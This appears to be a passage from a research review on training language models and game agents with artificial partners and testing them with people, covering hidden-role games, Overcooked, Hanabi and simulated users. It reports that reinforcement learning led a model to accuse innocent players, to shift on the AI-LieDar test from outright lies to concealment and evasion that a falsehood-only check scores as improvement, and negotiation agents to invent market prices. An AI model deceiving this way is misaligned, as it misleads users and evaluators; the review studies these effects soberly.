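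The model's behaviour suggests why the two skills differ. On the majority side, it learned to pool information and vote together. In Werewolves, one villager, the Seer, learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. After reinforcement learning, the Seer revealed a result in 63% of its speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. Sharing information helps the villagers no matter who plays the werewolves. On the hidden side, the model learned to lie by accusing innocent players, which it did in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%. An accusation works only if it convinces the other players, and Qwen3.8 may be harder to convince than Gemma.

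But the test was different for the two sides. The trained model filled every seat on its team, so the majority players faced a new opponent alongside copies of themselves, and copies can vote together more easily. A hidden player depends mainly on how the other side reads its behaviour, and the other side was new. The experiment therefore shows that the model can find hidden players among unfamiliar opponents, but not that it can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Putting one trained player on a team of other models would test whether it can.

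Skill at finding and skill at hiding also differ in models without this training. The six games come from a collection of 22 that *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) used to rank ten models with chess-style Elo ratings. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini ranked first in the majority role (1296) but mid-table as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B had a similar spy rating (1050) but the lowest majority rating (603). Improvement in one skill is therefore weak evidence of improvement in the other.

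The gain was small when both the game and the opponent were new. In held-out games against Qwen3.8, the trained model won 37.5% of the time, compared with 31.9% after imitation. The larger gain in held-out games against Gemma may partly reflect familiarity with Gemma. At step 180, 110 of the model's 196 wins in those games came from two hidden roles, the Resistance spies and the Chameleon.

### Copied speeches and overfitting

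In one Werewolves game, the Seer said that "Kathleen and Laura are pushing for Shirley to be targeted" and that this looked suspicious. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. All four then voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf.

The reward favours copying because a villager who copies the Seer usually votes correctly. Near-copies of earlier speeches made up 19% of the model's speeches after imitation training and 52% at step 120. Hidden players also repeated their opponents' words to blend in. GPT-6-Luna, a language model, rated the players' believability out of 10. Its average score fell from 6.5 to 5.5 over the same period, and its comments mentioned copying far more often. Copying then fell to 43% at step 180 and 24% at step 240, while believability rose to 6.0 and then 6.5.

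Over those last 60 steps, the model's win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in the held-out games. The whole drop came from the same two hidden roles. Resistance spies went from winning 52 of 60 games to 27, and Chameleons from 58 of 60 to 40. The spies sabotaged 60% of the missions they joined, down from 98%. Chameleons that had been caught named the secret word 37% of the time, down from 92%, and one of them guessed "moo", which had been its own clue.

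This is ordinary overfitting, in which a model becomes so specialised in its training tasks that it does worse on others. Nobody would have noticed it from the training games, because the model was still improving at them. A developer needs one set of held-out games to decide when to stop training and another to measure the result. The researchers used the same three games for both and recommend using separate sets.

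### Deception outside the games

The training also changed how the model lies in a different setting. In AI-LieDar, an existing test, the model plays an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product it is selling. He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations, with GPT-6-Luna playing the human and judging the answers.

The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62.1% of conversations. That fell to 46.6% after imitation and to 30.8% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning didn't make the model more honest. The share of truthful conversations was 26.2% before it and 23.9% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Partial lies, in which the model conceals the problem or gives an evasive answer, rose from 27.2% to 45.3%.

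The model had made a similar change in the games, where it stated fewer known falsehoods and made more accusations that nobody could check. In both settings, it moved towards deception that is harder to prove. The model kept this habit on a new task, although its skill at hiding didn't transfer to a new opponent. A safety test that counted only false statements would have recorded this change as an improvement.

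### Other partners, tests and judges

Four other projects trained language models in games or role-play, with different partners and different ways of deciding who did well.

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, February 2026) presents OMAR, a method in which a single model plays every participant in a conversation. The researchers used it in Werewolf and in SOTOPIA, a set of role-play scenes in which each character has a private goal, such as buying a car below a certain price.

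In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play in three two-player zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation. Their main aim was to improve general reasoning.

Two unrelated projects are called SocialRL. In the Microsoft project, Hua, Huang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each of six tasks, including haggling over a price, dividing supplies and scheduling a meeting (*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, 2026). In the other, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained four small models on role-play scenes with a reward for every turn (*SocialRL*, 2026).

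| Project | Who played the other roles in training | What was new in the test | What decided success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Frozen teammates and a frozen opponent | Three games and one opponent | Rules |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same model | The untrained model as partner, and new scenes | GPT-5 in SOTOPIA, rules in Werewolf |
| Liu and colleagues | The same model | Three or more games, opponents, and maths and science questions | Rules and answer keys |
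| Hua and colleagues | A counterpart with opposing interests | The five other tasks | Rules |
| Wang and colleagues | Four other models | Scenes adapted from film and television scripts | Language models |

When the same language model supplies both the reward and the test score, a higher score may mean only that the agent has learned to produce text which that model rates highly. In OMAR's role-play experiment, GPT-5 supplied both. The trained model outscored the untrained one on the qualities GPT-5 had rewarded, and by a wider margin on qualities outside the reward, such as seeking compromise. This makes it less likely that the model merely learned to match the scoring rules, but both sets of scores could have risen if GPT-5 generally rates agreeable language highly.

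Wang and colleagues addressed this problem by having three people rate 100 of the conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.93 with the judge model's assessments of whether a character had achieved its goal. The judge therefore seems reliable on conversations like these, though the raters only read them and did not take part. On the scenes from film and television, the gains went mostly to the weakest model. Gemma-3-4B rose from achieving 46.3% of its goals to 68.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B, already at 86.0%, reached 87.2%.

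Hua and colleagues tested every trained model on every task, which gives the clearest picture of how far a learned skill extends. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better deals. Craigslist and Marketplace both involve haggling over a single price. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. But Marketplace training lowered the score in a job negotiation with five issues from 0.479 to 0.371. Training on meeting schedules lowered the job score more, to 0.311, and lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. If training had produced a general skill at dealing with others, it should have raised scores on all six tasks, or at least not lowered them.

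The Craigslist agents also learned to bluff. Untrained buyers revealed their own target price in 52.7% of messages. An initial stage of imitation cut this to 1.0% and raised references to market prices from 3.7% to 29.6%. The task supplied no market prices, so the agents made some of them up. Made-up prices work against a counterpart that can't look up the real price, but a human seller often can.

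### When one model plays every side

In He and colleagues' experiment, the self-play model reached 68.6% in the training games after 40 steps without having encountered Gemma, about the same as the version with frozen partners at that stage. It collapsed near step 90, when its messages began running on until they hit the length limit, and restarting the run didn't help. The main run with frozen partners, its repeat and the ten runs that used less compute all finished without collapsing. In a compromise between the two methods, the trained model played its whole team against the frozen Gemma. This version matched the main run on the training games but levelled off at about 47% on the held-out ones.

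Jiang and colleagues point to one cause of such failures. In a game like Werewolf, one team always wins, however badly everyone plays, so self-play always rewards one side. If the model starts to ramble, its opponents ramble too, so its average reward doesn't fall, even though it would lose to a frozen opponent that still plays properly.

OMAR's training also failed without safeguards. Jiang and colleagues started from games between human experts, stopped training when the text deteriorated, and had GPT-5 check every turn. Turns that were unnatural, illogical or badly formatted received no reward of their own, even in games that the team won, so what the model learned depended on GPT-5's judgments as well as on who won under the game's rules. With these measures, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

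SPIRAL's models failed in the opposite way. Without a correction, they stopped writing out their reasoning, which shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none. The correction keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and A = R − b,

where b is the average for that role and α sets how slowly it changes. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first wins more often. If that player averages 0.4, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a win counts for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win counts for 1.4. The model no longer gets extra credit merely for moving first, and its reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

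Collapse also happens outside social games. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes it as common among models that set themselves problems and then solve them, and argues that filtering the problems matters more than redesigning the reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the variety of a model's outputs shrinks during such training, but more slowly if the role that sets the problems is frozen. That agrees with He and colleagues' result, though a model that sets problems is a very different training partner from one that plays a werewolf.

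In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues nevertheless found self-play better than training against frozen opponents. A model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on maths and science questions than the self-play model did. They conclude that it had learned to exploit Gemini. The two studies may disagree because SPIRAL's games have two players with opposed interests, where self-play has more theoretical support, while He and colleagues' hidden-role games also require teamwork. The studies also measured different things, since only Liu and colleagues tested maths.

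### Social skill, reasoning or familiarity with games

A model can win more often because it understands other players better, reasons better in general, or has learned the basics of taking part in a game.

Familiarity with games explains much of SPIRAL's improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, won 18.7% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, averaged over the three training games and three others. In noughts and crosses and in poker, it won less often than a player that moved at random. After self-play in all three training games, its average rose to 59.5%. But the ordinary version of the model, trained to follow instructions but not to play games, already averaged 57.6%. In the negotiation game, it won 46.2% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the self-play model.

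Results from Pig Dice, one of the new games, show how misleading it can be to test against a single opponent. Against Gemini, the base model won 0.2% of games and the self-play model won 99.8%, but the ordinary version won 97.6%. A model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of games against Gemini but 1.1% against models trained on the other two games.

This explanation fits He and colleagues' results less well. Their model could already follow instructions, and after imitation it made almost no malformed moves, even in held-out games, so the later gains must come from better play. Better play could still reflect familiarity with a type of game, since all six games involve discussion, suspicion and a vote. In a tournament of 17 games, the model's rating rose by 71 points in hidden-role games but didn't change significantly in bluffing games, simple matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma,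 or games about forming alliances.

General reasoning matters in hidden-role games. Across the ten models that He, Zhou and Sap ranked, ratings in these games correlated at 0.81 with scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.90 with scores on a test of understanding what others know and believe. With only ten models, the difference between these two correlations means little, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other.

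He and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen3 help separate what training added from what the model already had.

| Size of model | Training games, untrained | Training games, trained | Held-out games, untrained | Held-out games, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 29.2% | 80.8% | 19.7% | 36.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.3% | 81.1% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| 32 billion | 42.2% | 82.2% | 45.8% | 55.6% |

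Training almost eliminated the differences between the models in the games they practised, but not in new ones. The smallest model learned to win the training games about as often as one nearly 20 times its size, but it won barely more than a third of the new games. If training had mainly improved reasoning or a general understanding of other players, the smallest model should have come closer to the others in the new games too. Training most likely taught all three models specific habits, such as sharing information and voting together, some of which are useful in other hidden-role games.

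None of the five projects tested its trained agents with people. Human players would probably notice if four villagers gave the same speech, and might take it as proof that the four were working together. They might also stop trusting a teammate who refers to herself by name, whereas copies of the same model had no reason to distrust her for it.

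## Tests with human partners in cooperative games

People bring their own habits to a game and can learn their partner's habits while they play. Researchers have tested agents with people mainly in Overcooked and Hanabi, where the players share a goal. Depending on the agent, developers added more varied partners, more varied kitchen layouts, or records of human play to plain self-play.

### Self-play agents with people in Overcooked

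Later studies copied the kitchens and much of the design of the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest. In the game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained separate agents for each of five small kitchens. Some learned by self-play, some by population-based training, and some with an imitator, a network trained to copy the moves in recorded human games. Training with the imitator from the start worked badly in most kitchens because the agent let the imitator do all the cooking. In those kitchens, the researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually brought in the imitator.

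They then recruited 60 people online. Each person played 400-step games in all five kitchens, always with the same kind of agent. The agents that had trained with the imitator scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of those in the other two. In some cases, a person and one of these agents scored higher than a pair of people did.

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they played as if everyone would move in one direction around the loop, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The agents trained with the imitator used both pots and tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

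The advantage over self-play depends partly on which games are included. Some participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, either for this behavior or because they were incomplete. An agent released to the public would also meet uncooperative people, and with the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play agents narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

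Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for the lead. The imitator is less predictable than a self-play agent, so it may have helped by exposing its partner to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this was unlikely, but suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force even self-play to find ways of cooperating that people also use.

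### Varied partners

In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, reported that agents could do well with people after training only with other agents, provided that those agents were varied enough. Their method, fictitious co-play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they settle on different conventions.
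2. Save three snapshots of each one: before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end.
3. Freeze all 96 snapshots.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this collection.

Because the partners are frozen, they can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them. Using the early snapshots requires no extra training. When paired with a human proxy, agents trained with all the snapshots delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with the finished partners. Varying the partners' network designs as well didn't improve scores further.

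The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with the partners and kitchens in random order. Teams of a person and a fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries on average than teams with any other kind of agent, including agents trained with an imitator. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agents, and said other partners got stuck until the person moved out of the way.

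The result is strong evidence against plain self-play, but weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues collected about 16. Both teams used half of their games to build the imitator that the agent trained with. With more games, Strouse and colleagues might have built a better imitator and so trained a better agent.

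It is also unclear why the early snapshots help so much. They are meant to represent less skilled partners, but a half-trained agent doesn't behave like a less skilled person. An untrained network acts more or less at random, while a person who has just read the instructions knows what the pot is for, and nothing in training makes a half-trained agent's mistakes resemble human ones. People did spend much of the game standing still, which may matter because fictitious co-play gives an agent experience with such partners and self-play gives it little. The snapshots may therefore help by teaching the agent to carry on when its partner isn't helping, which fits the view that unfamiliar situations cause many failures in Overcooked.

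### Varied kitchens

Jha and colleagues kept self-play, training the agent with a copy of itself, and varied the kitchen instead. Their program starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, randomly places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters so that the task can still be completed, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agent trains in a new kitchen each time, and never in the five standard ones.

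Eighty people played 200-step games with the agents in two standard kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The agents had not trained in these kitchens, but they scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents that had. They scored lower than agents trained in the same kitchens with E3T, which makes the partner act at random part of the time and trains a network to predict the partner's actions.

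Jha and colleagues trained their agent only with itself, and their result challenges the conclusion many researchers had drawn from earlier failures that self-play alone can't prepare an agent for strangers in a cooperative game. The earlier failures probably happened because an agent trained in a single kitchen can earn full reward by memorising a route. In Counter Circuit, for example, one ordinary self-play agent always went clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. An agent trained in billions of kitchens can't rely on a fixed route, so it has to learn rules that depend on where the pots, the onions and the other cook are. Separate training runs may well produce similar rules, because the task largely determines them. Agents trained in many kitchens could work with both the clockwise and the anticlockwise agent, and they collided with people less often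 than any other kind of agent did.

This is consistent with the theory, because varying the kitchen removes only the conventions that depend on the kitchen, and some choices are arbitrary in every kitchen. In the simpler game with two green squares, Jha and colleagues' agents scored 0.93 with new partners, close to the 0.955 that perfect adaptation would earn. The researchers then added two pink squares that worked just as well, which raised the number of equally good solutions from two to four. The score with new partners fell to 0.40. That was still better than the 0.25 for fictitious co-play, but the agents evidently had trouble agreeing on a solution.

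The agents also learned to cooperate only in new kitchens, not in new games. Every kitchen had the same rules, ingredients and actions. Both cooks could see everything, and neither had to interpret a signal, the task at which self-play agents fail most reliably.

### Varied partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by adding random partner actions to training in many kitchens. In the standard kitchens, the average score when agents from separate runs played together fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The researchers suspected that the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

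Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined the two kinds of diversity in a method called CECP. They first trained several self-play agents, each in many kitchens, and saved early, middle and late snapshots of each agent. They then froze the snapshots and trained a new agent with them as its partners, again in many kitchens.

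The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Its training objective is

E[score] − λ · E[−log p(sₜ₊₁ | z, aₜ)],

where z is the network's summary of the game so far, aₜ is the agent's own action, sₜ₊₁ is the next state of the kitchen, and λ sets the weight of the prediction. The second term grows when the agent gives a low probability to what actually happens. The next state depends on what the partner does as well as on the rules, so an agent can't predict it well without anticipating its partner. Without this term, scores between separately trained agents dropped clearly.

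Results from a foraging game show why the researchers added varied partners. In the game, two agents score when they both go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents failed when the goals moved to new positions. Self-play agents trained with many different positions handled new ones well, but only with a familiar partner. With a new partner and new positions, they scored about half as much as CECP agents. Training with varied positions taught them to reach any goal, but each agent still had its own habit for choosing between the two.

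The same thing happens in Overcooked, though less severely. In one situation in the Coordination Ring layout, some agents trained in many kitchens preferred to start clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues use such differences in training, because a new agent that trains with both kinds has to work out which kind it is playing with.

The study with people had 73 participants. Each was assigned one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and played one 200-step game there with an agent from each of six methods. CECP agents had the highest average score in both kitchens, significantly above every other method, although four of the other five had trained in the kitchen used for the test. Participants also rated CECP agents as the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way.

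The comparison included fictitious co-play and self-play in many kitchens, but not E3T, which had scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' study. It is therefore unknown whether CECP is better than E3T. The CECP study also didn't pair people with a version of CECP that lacked the prediction term, so its results can't separate the effect of that term from the effect of varied partners.

CECP agents seem to adjust to their partners. In one situation, the top pot held two onions and the right pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to drop its onion in the nearer right-hand pot and leave the rest to its partner. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to complete the top pot itself. Zhang and colleagues could estimate from the agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late snapshot. In games with people, the same estimate loosely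 matched how much experience they reported having with the game. Early snapshots may therefore resemble inexperienced people, though perhaps only in that both get less done.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Of these methods, only training with an imitator uses human data. The imitator doesn't change during training, so the agent can learn to exploit its flaws. The agent may also behave in ways that work with the imitator but would confuse a person.

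A penalty for departing from human play addresses both problems. The agent picks action a with probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that an imitator of people would choose a, Q(a) is the score the agent expects after a, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 1 point more. With λ = 1, the agent chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it chooses B 94% of the time. If people chose B only once in 10,000 times, the agent with λ = 0.2 would choose it 1.5% of the time. It readily adopts the better of two moves that people make, but rarely a move they would never expect.

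Bakhtin and colleagues used this penalty for their Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus. For its planning, they assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ, high for those who play much like the imitator and low for those who calculate more. Diplodocus played with a low value. The tournament in which it scored about twice as much as DORA consisted of 200 games with 62 people, who didn't know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

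A high score in Diplomacy doesn't show that an agent is a good partner, since it can also come from taking advantage of others. In Hanabi, the agent can only do well if its partner does too. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied the penalty there in three stages, starting from about 235,000 games on a public website:

1. They combined an imitator with search under penalties of different strengths to generate 250,000 new games, and trained a second model on these. It represents players of several skill levels and plays better than the plain imitator.
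2. They trained an agent as a partner for this model, with a small penalty for departing from human play.
3. During real games, the agent searches ahead from each position to avoid serious blunders, while staying close to the policy it learned in the second stage.

For comparison, the researchers trained another agent as a partner for the plain imitator, without any penalty. They then recruited 56 people of varying skill. Each person played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Everyone had a random username, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't give them away.

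| Participants | With a human expert | With the agent without a penalty | With the agent with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| **All 56** | **14.54** | **16.73** | **17.18** |

The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. Without the two newcomers, it would shrink from 0.45 points to 0.09. Hu and colleagues therefore had experts play repeatedly with both agents, for up to 20 games per person. The agent with the penalty averaged 22.23 points, compared with 21.21 for the other (p = 0.097), and had more perfect games, 32% compared with 23% (p = 0.058). These results suggest an advantage with experts but don't establish it, and they can't show which of the three stages produced it.

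People, too, can play well within their own group but poorly with strangers. The human experts averaged 23.14 with each other but only 9.12 with beginners, because much of their effectiveness comes from conventions that beginners don't know. Both agents scored higher with beginners than the experts did.

### How much human data an agent needs

Dizdarević and colleagues used 101,096 two-player Hanabi matches to build the human proxies for their challenge. They released only 1,858 of these matches because few games have hundreds of thousands on record. They keep the proxies on their own server and give each team that registers an agent a single run of 1,000 matches, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies.

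The table shows the first results for two players. The top two rows are reference points that use the full data.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | Full data | 22.76 | 23 |
| Partner trained with an imitator | Full data | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Partner trained with an imitator | Released games | 19.41 | 20 |
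| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | Released games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 |
| Imitation alone | Released games | 2.12 | 0 |

Training with an imitator comes close to the best possible result when there is plenty of human data, but with only the released games it does worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human data. Penalizing an agent for departing from human play is even more sensitive to the amount of data, because the penalty is useful only if the imitator plays as people do. The method that produced the proxies, which uses this penalty, scored 10 points less with only the released games.

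The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the entries also differ in network design and amount of training. Fictitious co-play did poorly even though it used 36 self-play agents with four snapshots each, a larger collection than the one that had worked well in Overcooked. Hanabi has so many possible conventions that 36 runs may produce few that resemble human ones.

DeepSeek-R1, an early-2025 language model, had no training in Hanabi. Giving it a description of the community's conventions raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91, but it still lost all its lives in at least half of its games. Chirra and colleagues, working with policies written as code, found that later language models use such descriptions much better.

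### What a human proxy leaves out

These Hanabi scores matter only if the proxies behave like people. Dizdarević and colleagues checked this in several ways. The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of moves in human games kept out of training, slightly fewer than the imitators they started from. They gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. They also played well with the original imitators.

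All these checks use human games or games between models trained on human games. An agent with unusual habits leads its partner into situations that no human game contains, and the checks don't show what a person would do there. The proxies take the whole game into account, so they can react to a surprising move, but nobody has compared their reactions with people's. Dizdarević and colleagues say their proxies still need testing in games with people.

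Predicting people's moves is also different from playing well with them, because a good partner often makes different moves than a person would in its place. Of the agents that didn't use the full data, the pure imitator predicted human moves best but scored worst with the proxies. The partner trained with an imitator was second best at playing with the proxies and second worst at prediction among the seven agents tested on both.

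A proxy also represents only the people in its data, and the players in this dataset all follow one community's conventions. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, human experts were the best partners for other experts but, on average, worse partners for beginners than either agent. A proxy fitted to experts would therefore rank partners differently from one fitted to beginners. The unpenalised agent in that experiment averaged 23.19 with the imitator it trained with, but 16.73 with a mixed group of people.

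In Overcooked, the proxy's main limitation is that it doesn't learn during play as people do. Self-play agents in the Cramped Room kitchen kept to one route to the serving counter, and people soon worked out how to stay clear of it, but the proxy couldn't. Carroll and colleagues think the differences between methods were smaller with people than with the proxy because people compensated for the self-play agents' rigid behaviour. Testing with the proxy may also have favoured the agents trained with an imitator, since the proxy and the imitator learned from the same group of players. But the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers improved the agents' training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

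Later Overcooked proxies are often fitted to very little data. Zhang and colleagues used five human games per kitchen, and only three for Forced Coordination. Even so, the method that did best with the proxy also did best with people, both in their study and in Strouse and colleagues' study. The same was broadly true in Carroll and colleagues' study. Proxies seem good enough to identify a clearly better method in this game.

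Cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, predicts performance with people less consistently. Jha and colleagues' agents had higher cross-play scores than E3T agents, averaged over the five standard kitchens, but E3T agents scored higher with people in the two kitchens tested. Work on language-model assistants also commonly replaces people with user simulators, which raise many of the same doubts.

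### Small samples, short games and what people prefer

Tests with people have their own weaknesses, including small samples. Zhang and colleagues split 73 participants between two kitchens, so each of their averages for a kitchen comes from about 36 games. Jha and colleagues had 40 participants per kitchen. Samples of this size can reveal only large differences between methods. Both studies also used the same two kitchens.

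The games are also short. Each lasts 200 steps, half as long as those of Carroll and colleagues, and each participant played only one with each method. This is suitable for testing how an agent plays with a stranger, but it provides little evidence about longer partnerships. With practice, a person might learn to work around a rigid agent, or might find it harder to predict an agent that keeps adapting. Hu and colleagues' experts played repeatedly, but the reported averages combine their early and late games.

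People's preferences don't always match the scores. Strouse and colleagues found no significant difference in deliveries between agents trained with an imitator and agents trained in a population of co-learning partners, but people clearly preferred the agents trained with an imitator. In Jha and colleagues' study, people rated agents trained in many kitchens above the higher-scoring E3T agents. The difference in ratings was significant for agents that had also received some extra training in the test kitchen.

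Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents scored less partly because they went along with people's plans, even inefficient ones. A person who wants to stay in charge of the kitchen may see this as good teamwork, even if it lowers the score. But people's ratings can mislead too, since an agent can be pleasant to play with and contribute little. Developers need both measures, and have to decide how many fewer soups they would accept in exchange for a more agreeable partner.

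## Language models trained with artificial partners and tested with people

Someone who wants help with a blog post rarely explains everything in the first message. They ask for a draft, see what they dislike and request changes, so a good assistant has to find out what they want during the conversation. Developers who train assistants for this usually have another language model write the user's messages. As with the human proxies in Overcooked and Hanabi, how well the assistant then works with real people depends heavily on how closely the simulated user behaves like a person.

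The usual way to build a user simulator is to instruct an ordinary language model to play a user with a certain goal. This requires no human data. The alternative is to fine-tune a model on messages from real users, so that it learns to predict what a user would write next.

### The same assistant with two kinds of simulated user

Suh and colleagues compared these approaches in May 2026. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators and kept the judges and the training method the same. Each simulator was a version of the same larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training worked as follows:

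1. The simulator receives a short summary of what a real user wanted, based on a conversation in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and chatbots. The assistant doesn't see the summary.
2. The simulator and the assistant exchange up to five messages each.
3. Two other language models, which do see the summary, rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is its reward.
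4. Reinforcement learning compares five conversations that started from the same point and makes the better-rated replies more likely.

Each run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. The role-player had instructions to start with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

The researchers then recruited 283 people online. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it with two assistants at once for at least five turns. The two replies appeared side by side, the person picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A tie counted as half a win.

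| Assistant | Compared with | Share of choices it won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player | The untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | The untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | The one trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-player made no detectable difference to people. Training it with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear but moderate gain, since people still preferred the untrained assistant about four times in ten. They often described the assistant trained with the simulator as personal and attentive to earlier messages, though some found its replies too long. They found the one trained with the role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

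The assistant adapted to a partner that didn't behave like a person. The failure can't be due to two learners adapting to each other, because all the simulators were frozen.

This comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning the simulator with the effect of using real opening messages, because the fine-tuned simulator began every conversation with a real user's message, while the role-player in the human study wrote its own. To separate these effects, Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with two improved role-players. One began with real opening messages. The other did too, and was also given a random character, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. They tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and language models check it against a list of requirements.

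| Training partner | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and varied characters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator has an advantage of 7.9 percentage points over the plain role-player. Real opening messages account for about 3 of these points and varied characters for about 1. The remaining 4 or so must come mainly from how the simulated user continues the conversation.

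Each combination of simulator and assistant size had only one training run. The margins of error therefore cover differences between people or test conversations, but not chance differences between training runs.

### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, including a second fine-tuned simulator based on later WildChat conversations. The table shows the judges' average ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

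| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with varied characters | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with varied characters | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

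With the role-player, the first and last of the trained assistants look equally good, so a developer who tested only with it would have no reason to choose the one people preferred. With the fine-tuned simulators, the difference is about 10 points and grows as the conversation gets longer, probably because each odd reply from the user takes the assistant further from anything in its training.

Suh and colleagues suggest that testing with several simulators could be a practical substitute for testing with people. Such tests ranked these assistants correctly but overstated the improvement. The assistant trained with the role-player gained 12 points over the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulators, but people didn't prefer it. The judges that scored these tests had also supplied the reward during training, so the assistant may have learned what those judges reward as well as how to deal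 with users.

### Larger simulators and different tasks

A stronger language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user, perhaps because it can write more fluently without writing more like a user. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model playing varied characters with newer models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the resulting assistants beat the untrained one in 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons, respectively. The assistant trained with the original role-player won 61.3%, and the differences could be due to chance.

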